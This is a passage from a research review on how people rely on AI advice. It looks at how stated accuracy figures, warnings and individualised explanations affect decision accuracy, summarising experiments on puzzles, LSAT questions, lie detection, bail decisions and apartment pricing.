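One remedy is to tell participants how likely the prediction is to be right, given the details of the flight and what the model predicted. Another is to show them past cases with the details, the prediction and the outcome. Past cases would also help people learn how informative an explanation is. If people see only that the airline weighed heavily in a prediction, they can't tell whether such predictions tend to be right, but they could learn this from a set of examples.

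Hullman and colleagues examined 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which drew conclusions about shortcomings in people's decisions. Only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information to support such a conclusion in at least one condition. In the other 29, if researchers assigned people to different screens at random, they can still learn which screen leads to more correct answers. But they cannot tell whether the people who did worse reasoned badly or made a reasonable guess about information they weren't given.

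### Puzzles with a stated accuracy of 76%

In the first study of *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) told every participant that the AI's past accuracy was about 76% and measured what an explanation added. The participants were 27 master's students in science and engineering. They solved visual puzzles from the RAVEN collection, each of which shows a three-by-three grid of patterns with one panel missing and asks the solver to choose the missing panel from eight options.

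Participants answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. In one block of puzzles, the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied both the answer and a written explanation. In the other block, the answer came from DCNet, a neural network trained on these puzzles, and the explanation was a heatmap. Cohen and colleagues made the heatmap by blacking out one small area of the picture at a time and recording how much the network's score for its answer changed.

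| Stage | Accuracy | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer raised people's accuracy significantly (p < 0.001), but then seeing the explanation made no further significant difference (p = 0.96). Their confidence stayed flat after the AI's answer and rose after the explanation (p = 0.010). Cohen and colleagues call this rise in confidence without a rise in accuracy the persuasion paradox.

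A further analysis covers the 206 decisions in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. The percentages imply that the AI was right in 108 of them. Participants got 70 of those 108 right after seeing the AI's answer and 67 after seeing the explanation. In the 98 decisions where the AI was wrong, participants were right 33 times at each stage.

When the AI is right, participants can be right only by adopting its answer, so their accuracy on those puzzles is also the rate at which they followed correct advice. That rate went from 65% to 62% with the explanation. The explanation made people more confident but no more willing to take good advice. The accuracy figure may have already given them whatever reassurance the explanation could offer, or people who had answered a puzzle twice may have been reluctant to change their answer again.

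Cohen and colleagues got the 76% figure by combining DCNet's 87.9% accuracy on a standard test with Claude's 10 correct answers out of 16, so it was too low for DCNet and too high for Claude. It was also a poor guide to the disputed decisions, where the AI was right only 52% of the time. Participants were right in 50% of these decisions after seeing the AI's answer, so following it more often could barely have raised their accuracy. To make a difference, an explanation had to improve their judgement of individual puzzles.

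Participants resisted the advice selectively. Those who gave their first answer the lowest confidence rating adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time, while those who gave it the highest rating did so 35.9% of the time. This behaviour might explain why Lai and Tan's participants discriminated somewhat better when they knew the model's accuracy. Cohen and colleagues caution that holding firm when confident is useful only if the AI is wrong. They found no evidence that the link between confidence and adoption differed between written explanations and heatmaps.

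The study is too small to show that explanations add nothing. Cohen and colleagues did not calculate how many participants they needed to detect an effect of a given size (a power analysis), and they advise caution about the null results for this reason. The margin of error on the explanation's average effect would be about four percentage points either way if the explanation changed whether the answer was right in one disputed decision in ten, and about six if it did so in one in five. The margin is probably wider because the same 27 people answered repeatedly. The results are therefore compatible with a true gain of three to five points. The study also had no group that received a third attempt without an explanation, so it cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of another look at the puzzle.

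### Explanations compared with probabilities

In a second study, Cohen and colleagues divided 100 people into five groups of 20. Each person solved ten hard puzzles, and the AI's answer was right on six. Cohen and colleagues mention an accuracy statement only in their first study, so an explanation in the second could again have worked partly by reassuring people.

Unaided participants were right 24.6% of the time. Accuracy was 53.5% with the AI's answer alone, 55.0% with a heatmap added, 57.0% with a written explanation and 60.5% with the AI's probability for each of the eight options. With 200 decisions per group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about ten percentage points, so these results don't rule out a sizeable benefit or harm from explanations.

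The more striking difference was in error recovery, which Cohen and colleagues define as finding the right answer when the AI gives a wrong one. This is harder than rejecting wrong advice, because people must still choose among seven other options. They recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors (13 of 80 decisions) with a written explanation and 37.5% (30 of 80) with the probabilities.

The paper's claims about this gap changed in revision. The abstract states that interfaces showing probabilities achieve "significantly higher accuracy and error recovery" than explanations, and the results section reports a significant overall difference in recovery between the groups (p < 0.001). But the revised discussion says the differences were not statistically significant. It describes probabilities as the best support for the puzzles only "descriptively", and adds that neither probabilities nor either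 kind of explanation improved accuracy significantly over the AI's answer alone.

The original overall test also counted a sixth group that contained no new people. For this group, Cohen and colleagues reused the answers of the 20 people who had seen the probabilities and calculated how a rule for sharing decisions between them and the AI would have performed. The rule accepts the AI's answer when the AI's top two probabilities are more than ten percentage points apart, and otherwise keeps the participant's answer. It scored 69.5%. The revision uses that score as a reference point and excludes it from the comparisons between groups.

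The groups also worked on different puzzles with different models, a problem that a larger sample would not fix. Claude's answers came with written explanations, and DCNet's came with probabilities. Cohen and colleagues picked ten puzzles for each condition so that six of the model's answers would be right. DCNet's four errors may have been easier to spot than Claude's. If so, part of the gap in recovery was not caused by how the advice was presented.

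### A different result on logic questions

Explanations did much better in the third study, which used questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Eighty people in four groups each answered ten questions, again with six correct recommendations and four wrong ones.

| What people saw | Accuracy | Followed correct advice | Recovered from wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
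| With probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| With expert explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| With AI-written explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The AI-written explanation raised accuracy by 24 points over the AI's answer alone, far more than the roughly nine points that chance could plausibly produce. People followed correct advice more often, which contributed 16 points (0.6 × 26.7), and recovered from more errors, which contributed 8 (0.4 × 20).

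Reassurance could account for the 16 points, and a statement of the AI's accuracy might have produced some of them more simply. Reassurance could not account for the other 8, because greater trust in the AI would make people recover from fewer of its errors. Those 8 points would be more likely to remain if everyone already knew the AI's accuracy, although they rest on only 80 decisions per group. Cohen and colleagues print the same test statistic for recovery and accuracy, so one of the two is probably a copying error.

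The form of the explanations may partly account for the result. ChatGPT-5 wrote the LSAT explanations from a prompt that asked for one or two sentences on each of the four possible answers. For the puzzles, Claude had explained only the answer it chose. If readers saw the AI's comments on all four LSAT answers, they could have used them to argue against its choice.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that written reasons suit verbal problems, whereas people reading about a visual puzzle must translate the words back into shapes. Another possible reason they give is that ChatGPT-5 often reported very high probabilities even when its answer was wrong. The task, the model and the style of explanation changed together, so the experiments cannot show which of these mattered.

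### Before and after the algorithm fails

A warning about an algorithm's error rate may matter most after the algorithm makes a mistake. Ben David, Resheff and Tron (2021), in *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*, tested this with an online game about a lemonade stand. Each day, players saw a weather forecast and the price of lemons, then decided how many cups to make. An adviser then recommended a number, and players could switch to it or keep their own. They played for coins worth two cents each.

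The 449 players all received the same advice, under one of five labels. One label attributed the advice to a human expert and another to an algorithm, with no further detail. A third added that the algorithm used data from lemonade stands over several years. The last two kept that sentence and added to it. One added "with 90 percent certainty", and the other mentioned two more inputs, the player's previous sales and market demand.

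Only the recommended number changed from day to day. The list of inputs was not fully an individualised explanation, because it never showed what had mattered on a given day. The certainty phrase was worded like a confidence score but worked as a general assurance, since it was the same for every recommendation and roughly matched the adviser's record over the game. No group saw both the list and the certainty phrase.

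Of the players who read the 90% figure, 73% took the advice on the first day it was offered, compared with an average of 57% under the other algorithm labels. The adviser was then exactly right for several days, and the gap closed. By day 7, 85.5% of all players were taking the advice.

That day the adviser recommended ten cups, the maximum, and nobody bought any. Overall adoption fell to 61% the next day, a relative drop of 28%. It fell by 41% among players given no explanation, 21% among those who had read the 90% figure and 16% among those who had read the list of inputs.

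Staying with the adviser was a well-calibrated response for players who knew the figure, because an adviser that is right nine times in ten will sometimes be wrong. The list of inputs contained no such warning, yet players who saw it were at least as likely to stay with the adviser. Perhaps the list made the method look sound enough that one failure didn't put them off. Kahr's 2025 thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, reports that people also grow more tolerant of errors as they become familiar with an AI system, and notes that this tolerance is not always appropriate.

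These effects are less certain than they look from the percentages. The p-values for the first-day advantage and both smaller drops are between 0.029 and 0.050, and the study made many comparisons. When Ben David and colleagues controlled for age, gender and questionnaire answers, all three differences from the no-explanation group on those days were significant only at the 10% level.

The experiment also measured whether players took the advice, not how good their decisions were. Taking the advice was the best choice on every day but one, so a label that made players follow it more often would almost always have helped them. The labels could have ranked differently in a game where the adviser was often wrong.

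### When the algorithm's real accuracy varies

In *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) had participants estimate the jail sentences in 20 criminal cases, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. Participants were in one of four groups, which differed in whether the advice was high or low in accuracy and whether its explanation was human-like or abstract.

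People trusted the more accurate model more and relied on it more. Their reliance did not decline over the 20 cases, and their trust in the accurate model grew. Human-like explanations increased reliance only when the model was accurate, and a replication gave comparable results. An earlier report on the same kind of task, *It seems smart but it acts stupid*, likewise found that human-like explanations had no overall effect on trust but increased trust in accurate models.

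This pattern is encouraging for matching trust to the system's quality, since the more persuasive style did not raise trust in a poor adviser. In Lai and Tan's experiment, by contrast, random shading made people follow the algorithm more even though it gave them no information. Kahr and colleagues also found that trust in earlier cases predicted trust in later ones, and that trust and reliance influenced each other over time. An explanation that raises trust early could therefore keep affecting people's decisions long after they have seen how well the algorithm performs.

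However, Kahr and colleagues varied how accurate the advice was, not whether people were given a figure for its accuracy. Their comparison of two explanation styles shows which one people relied on more, but not whether either was better than no explanation. Relying more on an accurate adviser would normally bring estimates closer to the truth, but the reported effects are on trust and reliance, not on accuracy.

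### The missing four-group experiment

The most direct test would show one group only the recommendation, a second group the recommendation and the algorithm's accuracy, a third the recommendation and an explanation, and a fourth all three. If the explanation helps less when people know the algorithm's accuracy, the two kinds of information overlap.

No known experiment from 2025 or 2026 crosses stated accuracy with individualised explanations in this way and measures the accuracy of people's decisions. The first study by Cohen and colleagues covers half of the design, because everyone in it had the algorithm's accuracy figure, but its 27 participants are too few to rule out a useful benefit from explanations.

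Several recent experiments come close:

- *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) examines how trust responds to the degree of explanation and to introductory information about a model's performance and limitations. Its outcomes are judgements about the system, such as how trustworthy it seems, and not the accuracy of decisions.
- *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) crosses two kinds of explanation, and none, with high and low AI certainty in a fact-checking task. The certainty belongs to each claim, so it is a confidence score and not a general assurance.
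- *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) found that people rated a model as more trustworthy when its percentage figures were better, but that comparison did not measure decisions.
- Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, tested accuracy claims in one face-matching experiment and added the AI's similarity ratings in another. They did not combine the two treatments in one design.

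A suitable experiment would not have to be unusually large. Suppose people told the algorithm's accuracy are right 70% of the time, and an explanation would raise that to 75%. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the gain needs about 1,250 independent decisions in each of the two groups. Decisions by the same person are not independent, so the real requirement might be twice that, or about 120 people per group making 20 decisions each. Detecting a three-point gain would take nearly three times as many decisions. Testing for a five-point overlap between the two kinds of information would take about twice as many decisions per group as detecting a five-point gain, because the estimate combines the sampling error of four groups.

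In the accuracy-claim experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 94 people made about 4,500 decisions in each condition, so collecting that many is feasible. But the AI was wrong on 14 of the 192 pairs of faces, so only about 330 decisions per condition involved wrong advice. When an algorithm is this accurate, even a large experiment provides little evidence about whether explanations help people catch its errors.

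Researchers can include more wrong advice in a study by choosing cases the algorithm gets wrong, as Cohen and colleagues did to bring its accuracy to 60%. To test explanations fairly on such a set, researchers would have to tell participants the algorithm's accuracy on the selected cases, not its general accuracy.

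## How statements about an algorithm's overall quality change reliance

A general assurance can change a decision in three steps. Someone reads that an algorithm is right 80% of the time and revises their opinion of it. They compare that figure with how often they expect to be right themselves. If the algorithm's figure is higher, they follow it more often.

The outcome depends on the comparison as much as on the figure. Suppose a person and an algorithm disagree on a question with two possible answers, so that exactly one of them is right. If the algorithm is generally right with probability *a* and the person with probability *s*, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that the algorithm is right this time is

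*a*(1 − *s*) / [*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*s*]

This chance is above one half whenever *a* is larger than *s*. If the algorithm is 80% accurate, someone who is right 60% of the time should defer to it when they disagree, because it is right in 73% of those cases. Someone who believes they are right 85% of the time will put the chance at 41% and keep their own answer. Both may have understood and believed the 80% figure.

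Experiments have found that some people don't take in the figure they are given for an algorithm's overall quality, many misjudge their own skill, and a short run of results can influence people more than that figure does.

### Claims and experience

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested how long a model's stated accuracy continues to influence people after they have seen how the model performs. In the first experiment, 1,994 online workers predicted whether one person wanted to see the other again after each of 40 real speed dates. They read about both people, made a guess, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer.

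Yin and colleagues told some participants nothing about the model's accuracy. They told each of the others that it had been right for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the people in an earlier data set, and repeated this beside every prediction. All four claims were true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies. They used 40 dates on which all four models made the same predictions, so only the claim differed between groups.

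In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023), people followed the model more often when they read that it was 90% or 95% accurate than when they read 60%, 70% or no figure. Their final answers matched the model's about 80% of the time with a high figure and about 75% of the time with a low figure or none. There was almost no difference between 90% and 95%, or among 60%, 70% and no figure. A bonus of ten cents for each correct answer had no detectable effect, so low pay probably doesn't explain why people responded so little to the stated accuracy.

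A claim that the model was 70% accurate should have influenced people more than it did. Only 3.4% of all participants did as well as the model on the first 20 dates, where it was right 80% of the time. Of the roughly 400 people who read the 70% claim, 30 scored between 70% and 80%. So about nine in ten did no better than the claimed accuracy and would have benefited from following every prediction. Yet they followed the model no more than people who were given no figure, presumably because they didn't know how badly they were doing.

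Halfway through, each participant saw their own score so far and the model's. After that, all ten groups (five claims, with and without the bonus) followed the model more often. Before participants saw the scores, the claim explained 6% of the variation in how often they switched to the model's answer, and afterwards it explained 1.4%.

The increase included people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate, although it scored only 80%. Missing the advertised figure evidently did not by itself lower their trust. Yin and colleagues then looked at people who had read that the model was 60% accurate and who scored between 60% and 80% themselves. If these people had been comparing their own score with the claimed accuracy, they should have trusted the model less after learning their score. Instead, they switched to its answer 11 to 15 percentage points more often. Yin and colleagues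 conclude from this analysis, which they had not planned in advance, that people mostly compare their own score with the model's observed score.

Two further experiments, with 757 and 1,042 participants, varied how well the model did in the first half:

| Claims compared | Model's observed accuracy | Did the claim still matter after feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| None, 60%, 70%, 90%, 95% | 80% | Yes, but less |
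| 60%, 90% | 55% | No |
| 60%, 90% | 100% | Yes |
| 50%, 90% | 55%, 80% or 100% | Yes |

The second and fourth rows seem to conflict, since both include a model that did badly. Yin and colleagues suspect that the gap between 50% and 90% was wide enough to produce a detectable effect, but the gap between 60% and 90% was not.

Participants often gave reasonable weight to the 20 cases they saw, though 20 cases are weak evidence about a model. A model that is 90% accurate will get 16 or fewer of 20 right about 13% of the time, so seeing 80% is only weak evidence against a claim of 90%. It will get 11 or fewer right less than once in 10,000 tries, so people who saw 55% had good reason to discard that claim. Among participants who read 90% and then saw 55%, even those who had scored below 55% themselves did not follow the model significantly more. Yin and colleagues also warn that an unlucky start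 could turn people against a good model.

These experiments measured how often people followed the model, not how accurate they became. But the model outscored 97% of participants, so following it more often would usually have helped.

Explicit accuracy figures also seem to affect reliance more than vague expectations do. *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information* (Cillo, Sessa and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from algorithms, from human experts and from systems that combine the two. Participants expected the combined systems to be the most accurate but did not use their advice more. When they received explicit accuracy information, they used advice from all three sources more, and they used the more accurate sources most. These findings also concern the use of advice and don't establish that people's answers improved.

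### Understanding the figure without acting on it

People may underuse good advice because percentages mean little to them. A study by He and colleagues tested this with 281 online participants, who decided whether to approve ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from a system that was right on seven of them. One group saw only the advice. A second group also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third read that figure with an analogy, such as that the system was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast, the punctuality of French trains or the AstraZeneca covid vaccine.

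Participants were right 54% of the time with the advice alone, 55% when they were also told the algorithm's accuracy, and 48% when an analogy was added. Stating the accuracy without the analogy did not significantly change participants' own accuracy or their reliance. The margin of error for the effect on their accuracy is about four percentage points either way, so there may have been a small benefit. The stated accuracy, 75%, was also close to the range in which Yin and colleagues had found no effect. By contrast, Lai and Tan's participants followed the model more even when told it was 50% accurate, but they had not first given their own answer.

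The analogies significantly lowered accuracy but did not significantly change any measure of reliance, so it is unclear how they lowered accuracy. He et al. suggest that the analogies made the risk of error more vivid. One participant wrote that the weather is unpredictable and even experts can't be sure. In a follow-up, 248 people each saw all three analogies and relied on the system about equally with each. That study had no group without analogies, so it could not confirm that analogies lower accuracy.

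Poor understanding of the percentage does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Participants' comfort with numbers did not predict how they responded to the analogies. Those who knew the subject of their analogy well felt they understood the system better but did not rely on it differently. Of the 57 people who disliked the analogies, 14 said the percentage was already clear enough.

He and colleagues think participants overestimated their own ability. They did not measure this, but people did poorly on the task without help. In a pilot, 20 people working alone were right 43% of the time, worse than guessing, partly because the researchers had deliberately included hard cases.

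The main study's results are consistent with this. He and colleagues report that participants' errors divided about evenly between rejecting correct advice and accepting wrong advice. Together with the overall accuracy of 52%, this implies that people followed about 65% of the correct advice and 79% of the wrong advice. Discrimination, the difference between these rates, was therefore about −14 points. Someone who ignored the system and was right 43% of the time would produce the same gap, because their answers would match wrong advice more often than correct advice.

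The participants nevertheless looked well calibrated to the system. They followed about 70% of its recommendations, and it was right in 70% of cases. If they had followed every recommendation, they would have scored 70%, 18 points more than they did.

Telling people that they are unlikely to beat an aid may not be enough either. In a 1986 experiment, Arkes and colleagues asked participants to judge from three grades whether students had made the honours roll, and gave them a simple rule that was right 70% of the time. Some read that most people can't do better than the rule and that those who try do much worse. Most still departed from the rule and scored lower than they would have by applying it. They departed from it more when they received feedback on their answers, whereas Yin and colleagues later found the reverse with their single summary screen.

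### An accurate lie detector that people overruled

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked people how they compared with the algorithm. Participants read ten short accounts of events such as an operation or a car accident, half of them deceptive. Each account came with a verdict from a fictitious AI lie detector whose accuracy was either 54% or 89%. Both the AI and the participants judged each account on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true).

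Loconte and colleagues recruited 493 people and excluded 52, about one in ten, for failing to pick the stated accuracy out of six options after the task. An assurance cannot work as intended on people who don't remember it. Other exclusions left 373 participants.

Loconte and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true account gets a higher truth rating than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect sorting. The better AI scored 0.90 alone, but people who had its verdicts scored 0.76. People who had the weaker AI's verdicts scored 0.57, which was not significantly different from that AI's own score of 0.54.

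The fall in AUC from 0.90 to 0.76 means that people must have changed the AI's ranking of the accounts by truthfulness, and on balance they made it less accurate. If they had only softened the AI's verdicts by moving every rating halfway towards the middle of the scale, the ranking and the AUC would have stayed the same.

After the task, participants compared themselves with the AI on a scale from 1 (the algorithm performs better) to 10 (I perform better). People who had worked with the 89% accurate AI averaged 5.95, slightly above the middle of the scale, even though earlier research reviewed by Loconte and colleagues found that ordinary people detect lies at about chance. The high accuracy figure had some influence, since people with the 54% accurate AI rated themselves higher, at 6.51, but it left most of the overconfidence in place.

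Participants who rated themselves more highly moved further from the AI's verdicts. The correlation was moderate (0.34), and because the self-rating question came last, disagreeing with the AI may have partly shaped their answers. Loconte and colleagues also paid everyone the same amount regardless of accuracy, so participants lost no money by following their own hunches.

People's ratings moved further from the AI's verdict when the AI was more confident, especially when it judged an account deceptive. Loconte and colleagues had expected people with the accurate AI to stay closer to its confident verdicts. On average, people rated an account 19 points more truthful than the AI did when it judged the account deceptive, and 5 points less truthful when it judged the account true.

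Part of this pattern comes from the rating scale. Someone who left every rating at the midpoint, without reacting to the AI's confidence, would differ by less than ten points from its least confident verdicts and by at least 40 from its most confident ones. When Loconte and colleagues measured the size of each departure regardless of direction, departures grew with confidence for "deceptive" verdicts but not for "truthful" ones. People therefore mainly resisted confident accusations. Loconte and colleagues point out that people normally assume others are honest, and that calling someone a liar has negative social consequences. Neither reason depends on how accurate people think the AI is, so a better accuracy figure would not remove this resistance.

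The 89% claim reduced resistance somewhat. People raised the truth ratings of accused accounts by 17 points with the 89% accurate AI and by 22 with the other. But the two groups also saw advice of different quality, so the claim may not explain all of this difference.

### Using one figure differently on easy and hard cases

People can use a single accuracy figure more effectively when they know which cases are too hard for them, as three experiments with psychology students at the University of New South Wales in Sydney show. Researchers gave the students an algorithm that was right 70% of the time and told them it would be wrong the other 30%. The experiments mixed cases that people find easy with cases on which people barely beat chance.

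In one version of the first experiment, 55 students classified mammograms as cancerous or normal. In the other, 32 students watched a cloud of moving dots and judged whether the dots that moved together were going left or right. The algorithm's recommendation appeared automatically on some trials. On the easy cases, students with a recommendation were right about 90% of the time, so they must have overruled most of the algorithm's mistakes. On the hard cases, they moved towards its advice. Their accuracy with a recommendation was 13 points higher for mammograms and 4 points higher for dots, but still only about 60%, ten points below what they would have scored by accepting every recommendation.

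The second experiment used only the dots and let 162 students decide when to ask for help. Pressing a key showed the algorithm's answer after a one-second delay. Before the test, all students practised on easy displays with feedback, and half also practised on hard ones.

| | Easy displays | Hard displays |
|---|---|---|
| Student's accuracy in practice | 94% | 53% |
| Algorithm's accuracy | 70% | 70% |
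| How often students asked for help, easy practice only | 8% | 30% |
| How often students asked for help, easy and hard practice | 8% | 40% |
| Accuracy in the test | 95% | 61% |

The students' practice scores average 73.5% on a set that is half easy and half hard. Following the algorithm on every display would give 70%. The best simple policy, working alone on the easy displays and following the algorithm on the hard ones, would give about 82%. The students scored 78% in the test, roughly halfway between their practice average and that policy's score, though practice may account for some of the gain.

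A general assurance can help people decide case by case when to rely on the algorithm here, because their own chance of being right varies while the algorithm's accuracy stays at 70%. Their chance ranges from about 95% on some cases to about 53% on others, and they can often sense the difference. They should keep their own answer when they expect to do better than 70% and take the algorithm's when they don't, which requires no explanation of individual predictions. Participants in Cohen and colleagues' first puzzle study were selective in a similar way.

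Practice on hard displays raised requests for help without making students better at the task, which suggests that they had learned how little they could see. The loan and lie-detection participants lacked this information about their own ability. Regular summaries of the students' scores had no overall effect on requests for help, but students who had practised only on easy displays asked less often when they got these summaries, perhaps because they used them to track their improvement.

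A third experiment, with 65 students, tried to get people to follow the best policy. Everyone practised on hard displays and saw the algorithm's score next to their own after each block. Half also read that they could get 70% of hard displays right by using the algorithm on them. These students asked for help on 56% of hard displays, compared with 47% for the other students. They got 65% of hard displays right, compared with 63%. Neither difference was significant. Some students said they wanted to compete with the algorithm, and the delay may have discouraged others from using it.

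Knowing the 70% figure may have helped students tolerate the algorithm's mistakes. Early on, some students asked for its answer on easy displays, where they could see when it was wrong. Those who saw more errors did not ask for noticeably less help on hard displays later. The researchers credit the 70% figure with preparing students for errors. The 90% figure may have done the same for players in the lemonade-stand game.

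Every student in the experiments knew the accuracy figure, so the experiments can't show how selectively people would have asked for help without it. People might well seek help on hard cases whatever they know about the helper.

The students had learned when the algorithm's judgement was better than their own, but they could not identify its errors on hard displays. When they asked for advice on these displays, they accepted it more than 80% of the time on average, whether it was right or wrong.

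Finally, the researchers made the algorithm equally accurate on easy and hard displays, and in the last two experiments they told students so. Cases that are hard for people are often hard for algorithms too. Suppose an algorithm is right on 90% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones, which still averages 70%. A person who is right on 95% of easy cases and 53% of hard ones, and who is told only the algorithm's average, would defer to it on the hard cases and lose accuracy. Reporting the algorithm's accuracy separately for easy and hard cases would correct this.

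### Warnings about an algorithm's limits

Unlike a general assurance, a warning lowers people's estimate of the algorithm, so it should reduce reliance where people had trusted the algorithm too much. Lai and Tan cite a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that requires such a warning before judges use algorithmic risk assessments in sentencing (*State v. Loomis*, *Harvard Law Review*, 2017). These assessments predict how likely an offender is to commit another crime.

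Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the court's remedy in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. They recruited 878 Americans with jury experience and gave them 50 past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant reoffended within two years. Participants saw a machine prediction, estimated the likelihood of reoffending and decided whether to grant bail.

The warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of that likelihood, but not their bail decisions. They also did not make participants better at identifying the defendants who reoffended. The results were essentially the same when Engel and Grgić-Hlača put the warnings in plain language and added that the machine's predictions had low accuracy. Bail decisions also stayed the same when participants saw the prediction from the start rather than after deciding alone, and when the set contained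 more defendants accused of violent crime.

A warning can change someone's estimate of risk without changing their decision, because bail is a yes-or-no choice. Someone who refuses bail whenever the risk seems to be above 50% will refuse it at both 70% and 60%. The warning changes the decision only when the estimate is close enough to the person's threshold for a small shift to cross it.

Participants were also not obviously wrong to decide as they did, because an algorithm's low accuracy is a reason to overrule it only for people who can predict more accurately.

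Engel and Grgić-Hlača found that feedback and payment for correct answers had a small, only weakly significant effect on decisions. When they also added striking graphical warnings, participants followed the advice significantly less. But participants cut back more when the advice was closer to the truth, so the warnings made their decisions worse.

In a hypothetical example, an algorithm is right 65% of the time and people follow 80% of its advice, whether right or wrong, which makes them 59% accurate. A warning then reduces the share they follow to 70% of correct advice and 75% of wrong advice. They accept fewer of the algorithm's mistakes, but their accuracy falls to 54% because they also reject more of its correct advice, and the algorithm gives more correct advice than wrong advice.

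The participants were laypeople making decisions about strangers from written descriptions. Judges who use the same tool regularly could learn where it tends to fail, which they cannot learn from a standard warning attached to every case.

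## How explanations change responses to right and wrong advice

A warning or an accuracy figure is the same whether the advice is right or wrong, but an explanation of an individual prediction changes from case to case, so it might show people where the algorithm has gone wrong. Studies usually test this by giving some people only the recommendation and others the recommendation with an explanation. If explanations improve judgement, they should widen the gap between how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. Both rates should rise by similar amounts if the explanations are merely persuasive.

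### Experiments up to 2021

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran the four apartment-price experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* with 3,800 online workers. Everyone saw the same apartments and predicted prices. Some also saw how the model calculated those prices, for example by adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. These weights were the same for every apartment, but anyone who saw them could work out why a particular apartment got its price.

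On ordinary apartments, people who saw a simple model's weights followed its prices no more closely than people who saw a more complex model whose workings were hidden. But when the model badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the weights stayed closer to its price than people who could not, so their own estimates were worse. The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

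In the third experiment, people priced every apartment themselves before they met the model, and seeing its weights no longer made them correct it less. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd layout. They tested this in the fourth experiment by showing some participants a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the weights again led people to correct the model less if they got no message, but made no significant difference if they did. The weights seem to have done harm by taking up attention, since they did not make people follow the model more in general.

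In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021) had 300 participants read short profiles and make yes-or-no predictions about either whether a person earned more than a set income or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. The AI was right about 84% of the time on income and 69% on reoffending. Its explanations were short rules listing the facts that were enough to determine the AI's prediction, regardless of the rest of the profile.

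On the income task, people were more accurate with the AI than without it, but adding the rules did not improve accuracy significantly (p = 0.28). On the reoffending task, neither the predictions nor the rules made a significant difference. People followed correct advice more often than wrong advice, and the rules did not significantly change how much they followed either kind. Of the 200 people who had the AI's help, 14 scored higher than the AI did on their cases. Ten of them had seen only predictions and four had also seen the rules, which would be surprising if the rules exposed errors.

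In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) argued that explanations had looked helpful in earlier studies partly because the AI was more accurate than the people using it. They therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. More than 1,500 online workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from the LSAT. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and a confidence score, so the experiment measured what explanations added to these.

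Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task beyond showing the AI's answer and confidence score. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer. These averages combine two opposite effects. On both beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Correct advice outnumbered wrong advice by more than five to one on the beer reviews, so the average loss per piece of wrong advice had to be over five times the average gain per piece of correct advice for the two to cancel out.

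Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people did about 5% better if they saw its highlights. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot those mistakes unaided and may have learned from them to rely on the AI less.

The LSAT explanations show why a reader might struggle to tell good advice from bad. One of the researchers condensed a preparation book's explanations of the correct answers, then wrote arguments for the wrong answers in the same tone and at the same length. When the AI chose a wrong answer, participants saw a competent argument for it. Highlighting evidence for the two most likely answers made people somewhat less inclined to follow the AI's mistakes, but did not make them more accurate overall.

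### What the meta-analyses compare

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled the results of 44 studies from nine papers, according to *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of the field. People did better with AI help than without it, but no better with explained predictions than with predictions alone. Explanations seemed to work better with text than with tables of data.

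In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled over 300 results from more than 100 experiments, but they mainly compared people working with an AI to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Their newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), uses AI agents to find and code studies of generative AI. By October 26, 2026, it held 1,955 results from 420 papers.

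| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|
| Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) | Explained predictions against predictions alone | No effect found |
| Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) | People with AI against people alone | +0.64 |
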